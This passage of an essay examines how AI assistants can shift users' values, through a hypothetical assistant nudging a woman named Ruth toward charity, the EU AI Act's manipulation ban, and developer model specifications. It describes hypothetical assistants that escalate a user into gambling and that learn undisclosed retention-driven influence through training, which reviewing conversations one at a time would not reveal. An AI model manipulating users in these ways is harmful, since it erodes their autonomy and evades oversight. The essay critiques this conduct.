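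The budget favours influence that wears off, because a lasting change would eventually exhaust a budget of any size. Ruth's daily divergences add up to about 3,340 over the year. If the assistant then stops and she stays generous, they add up to the same amount again in the next 183 days, although nobody is influencing her any more. Comparing averages can also miss influence. If an assistant were equally likely to make Ruth 20 points more generous or 20 points less, her expected generosity would not change, so the divergence would be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this because it compares the probabilities of every sequence of conditions.

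A later version could fix these faults, and Kanwal and Tran call theirs a sketch. Choosing the baseline is a more lasting problem. They suggest that for education, the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no intervention. If Ruth's baseline is a generous friend who makes similar suggestions, her assistant may have had no excess influence.

### Teachers and therapists

Several of these rules would also prohibit good teaching. A teacher who gets bored fourteen-year-olds to read a poem a day is doing much the same as Ruth's assistant, and hopes for a similar result. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea to Aristotle, who argued that moral education should shape desire through habit. They also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue against taking preferences formed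 under inequality at face value. For example, a woman who has learned all her life to put herself last may tell her assistant that she doesn't want anything.

Giving every version of a person a veto could block helpful changes, such as those people make in therapy. A man with a gambling addiction may, at the moment, want nobody to interfere. If that version of him can refuse on behalf of all the others, the chatbot can't try to help him stop gambling.

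But school and therapy usually have safeguards that Ruth's assistant lacks. Pupils know that their teachers are trying to change them. Most patients have asked for help and can leave, and a therapist may answer to a professional body. These safeguards matter more than how good the goal is, because a company could use the same nightly suggestions to make Ruth loyal to a shampoo brand.

Ruth's new generosity may also have a downside. An OECD article mentions moral licensing, in which people nudged into behaving well in one setting may behave worse in another. Ruth might give her pound every evening and then feel entitled to ignore her brother's calls.

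The simplest remedy is for the assistant to ask Ruth's permission first and tell her that its suggestions may change what she cares about. If she agrees, the original Ruth's score is probably no longer negative, and most of the objections become weaker. But asking permission is also a small request, and Ruth may tap "yes" out of politeness and then feel committed. The assistant should therefore ask again a few weeks later and stop unless she still wants to continue.

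### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly its rules for high-risk systems, but left this prohibition unchanged.

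The prohibition applies only to systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The aim or effect must also be to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must also cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The final version is much wider than the 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues quote, which covered only subliminal techniques and physical or psychological harm.

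The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. They list severity, duration and reversibility as factors in judging harm. They also note that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, for example by exploiting human feedback. That would cover chatbots like those Williams and colleagues trained, if what the chatbots did to real users met the other tests.

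Ruth's assistant passes easily. She can see its suggestions, nothing impairs her judgement, and she comes to no harm. That seems right, but a worse case might pass for similar reasons. Suppose a betting company's assistant invites a user to predict football scores for fun, then to compare predictions with friends, and then to stake ten pence. A year later he is losing £400 a month and enjoys betting too much to stop. The harm is significant, and the Act's preamble expressly includes harm that accumulates over time.

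The other two tests are harder to meet. Each invitation was open and truthful, and the assistant did not impair his ability to decide at any single moment. When he bets the £400, he is doing what he now wants to do. A regulator would have to treat the whole sequence as one manipulative technique, and then show that he would not have become a gambler without it. Documents showing that the company had planned the sequence would help with the first point, but there might be none if the assistant had merely learned that small invitations lead to larger stakes.

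If the change is political, as on X, it may be difficult to point to any significant harm, because each person shifts only a little and many would say they had simply learned something. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* discusses performative power, a measure that would suit such cases better. Hardt and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and defined it as a firm's ability to change a whole population through its algorithm. Regulators could estimate it with randomised experiments without having to decide whose choices the firm had distorted, though they would still need to say which changes are bad.

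### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, nearly settles Ruth's case. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage from the October 2026 version, under which the model should consider how users might respond if they had more information or time to think. Before someone sends an angry email, for instance, the model can mention that they might regret it. This might have helped some of the people who regretted messages Claude had drafted for them. But the model must not treat its prediction of what users would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Ruth's assistant could therefore mention the food bank or offer to make regular suggestions, but it could not start a year of suggestions just because it expected her to be glad of them.

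It also could not do so for the food bank's sake. OpenAI said in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If they did, the company would have to decide moral questions for its users.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October version, lists human agency among the document's five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also has principles it calls red lines, which prohibit using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. These were already in its *Model Spec* (2025), and Mowshowitz reports that they are unchanged.

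Another new part of the document explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. This could bring back the problem, because the assistant's records may reflect habits that it prompted. After a year of suggestions, its memory would show a woman who gives to charity every evening, and further suggestions would seem faithful to her intentions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little help with difficult cases. A user whose preferences the assistant has shaped would be a more useful example.

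The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its models, tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It also tells Claude to consider whether people who come to rely on it would endorse that reliance on reflection.

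Ruth's assistant could pass the disclosure test by telling her that its suggestions may make her more generous. That would be fairer to her, but it might not reduce the effect, just as warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence. The test works less well for influence that a model learned in training. An assistant rewarded for keeping its users might learn to make small suggestions because people who accept them tend to stay, without having any aim to disclose. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. To find a mismatch of this kind, a developer would need a randomised comparison of users' values over many months. Reading Ruth's conversations one at a time would not reveal it, because every suggestion in them is harmless.
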